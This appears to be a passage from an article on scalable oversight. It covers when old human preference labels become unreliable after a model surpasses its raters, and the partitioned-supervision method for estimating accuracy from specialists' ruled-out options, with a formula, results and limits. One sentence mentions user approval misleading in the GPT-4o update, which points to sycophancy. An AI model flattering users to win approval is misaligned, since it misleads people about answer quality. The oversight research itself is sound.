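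If raters correctly preferred one weak answer to another in 2023, that label is still correct after the model improves, although it may be of little use for judging a current model's answers. The labels to worry about are those made after the model had surpassed the raters. A developer who has kept dated check sets can estimate when that happened for each subject.

Rechecking every old label would be too expensive. Suppose a developer has 50,000 old labels on drug interactions. At $42 per specialist label, rechecking them all would cost $2.1 million, but rechecking a random sample of 200 would cost $8,400. If only 40% of the sampled labels are right, the true figure is very likely below half (the 95% interval is 33% to 47%), and the developer should retire the whole set. If 85% are right, it makes more sense to keep the set and have specialists relabel the most suspicious pairs, selected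 using Xu and colleagues' method.

If a label records only an overall preference, the developer can't discard a rater's mistaken judgment of the facts and keep their sound judgment of the tone.

Ordinary raters still know what they want from a model, even when it knows more than they do about a subject such as chemistry. Someone who asked for a short reply knows whether the reply is as short as they wanted. To test whether an explanation is clear to a patient, raters' feedback can include the patient's account, after reading it, of which tablets to take and when. This is a better test than asking whether the explanation seemed clear, because people can misread something and still feel they understand it. The people who will use the product should rate humour, style and other matters of taste.

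Users' approval can still mislead, as it did with the GPT-4o update, and their satisfaction should never count as evidence that a technical answer is correct.

### Tasks beyond any one specialist

Some questions span so many specialities that no single person can answer them. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but still be sure that it isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that such partial judgements are enough to estimate a model's accuracy.

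The method, *partitioned supervision*, applies to questions with K possible answers, each belonging to a different specialist's field:

1. Pick one of the K options at random for each question.
2. Ask the specialist responsible for that option whether it is the answer.
3. If the specialist says yes, record the full answer. If not, record only that the option is wrong.
4. Among the questions with a ruled-out option, count how often the model chose something else. Call that share q.

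The estimate is then

accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2).

Suppose each question has four options and 90% of the model's answers avoid the option the specialist ruled out, so q is 0.9. The other 10% match the ruled-out option, so they are wrong. Because the specialist rules out one of the three wrong options at random, a wrong answer matches it one time in three. This means 30% of the model's answers are wrong and its accuracy is 70%, as the formula gives.

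A label that rules out one option carries less information than a full answer, so the developer needs more of them. If each question has K options and the model's accuracy is A, it takes 1 + (K − 2)/A of these labels to match the precision of one full answer. That is about 3.9 labels with four options and 70% accuracy, but 71 with 16 options and 20% accuracy.

Yin and colleagues tested the formula on exams with known answers, using the small model GPT-5 nano. The figures after ± show the typical random error in a single run.

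| Test | Full answers only | Same number of ruled-out options | Both combined | All answers in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, questions from many subjects | 78.3% ± 2.4 | 77.0% ± 8.0 | 78.0% ± 1.8 | 78.0% |
| MedQA, medical licensing questions | 92.9% ± 1.5 | 92.7% ± 2.7 | 91.9% ± 1.1 | 92.7% |
| GPQA | 64.2% ± 4.4 | 59.2% ± 9.4 | 65.1% ± 3.3 | 59.5% |

The accuracy estimated from ruled-out options was roughly right but had much larger random error. The combined estimate, which gives more weight to the more precise kind of label, varied the least of the three, but it also used more labels, with K − 1 ruled-out options for each full answer.

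The method did poorly on 496 Japanese financial reports that the model had to sort into 16 industries. It estimated the model's accuracy at 10.8% from ruled-out options alone, with a typical error of 16 percentage points, while full answers gave 19.4%. With 3,269 reports, the typical error fell to about 6 points.

The researchers also used these estimates as a training signal. Two programs searched automatically for better ways to organise a model's work, such as having it draft and then criticise an answer, and kept the designs with the best estimated accuracy. On GPQA, mathematics and medical abstracts, these designs beat handmade ones. The search changed how the model worked without retraining it. Yin and colleagues ran each search with the raw share q and again with the corrected accuracy, then reported the better result, which probably makes the gains look somewhat larger than they are.

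No real specialists took part. The researchers simulated them by creating the ruled-out options from the known answers, so the simulated specialists never made a mistake. Real specialists would make mistakes, and the formula magnifies them. With four options and a model that is right 80% of the time, specialists who wrongly rule out the correct answer one time in ten would lower the estimate to about 73%. A developer could then conclude that the model was still worse than the specialists when it had already passed them.

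The questions must also divide neatly among the specialists. Yin and colleagues suggest that software faults might divide this way, because the engineers responsible for each component can often say that a fault isn't in theirs. An illness that affects both the heart and the lungs would be harder to assign, because two specialists could each claim it or each leave it to the other.
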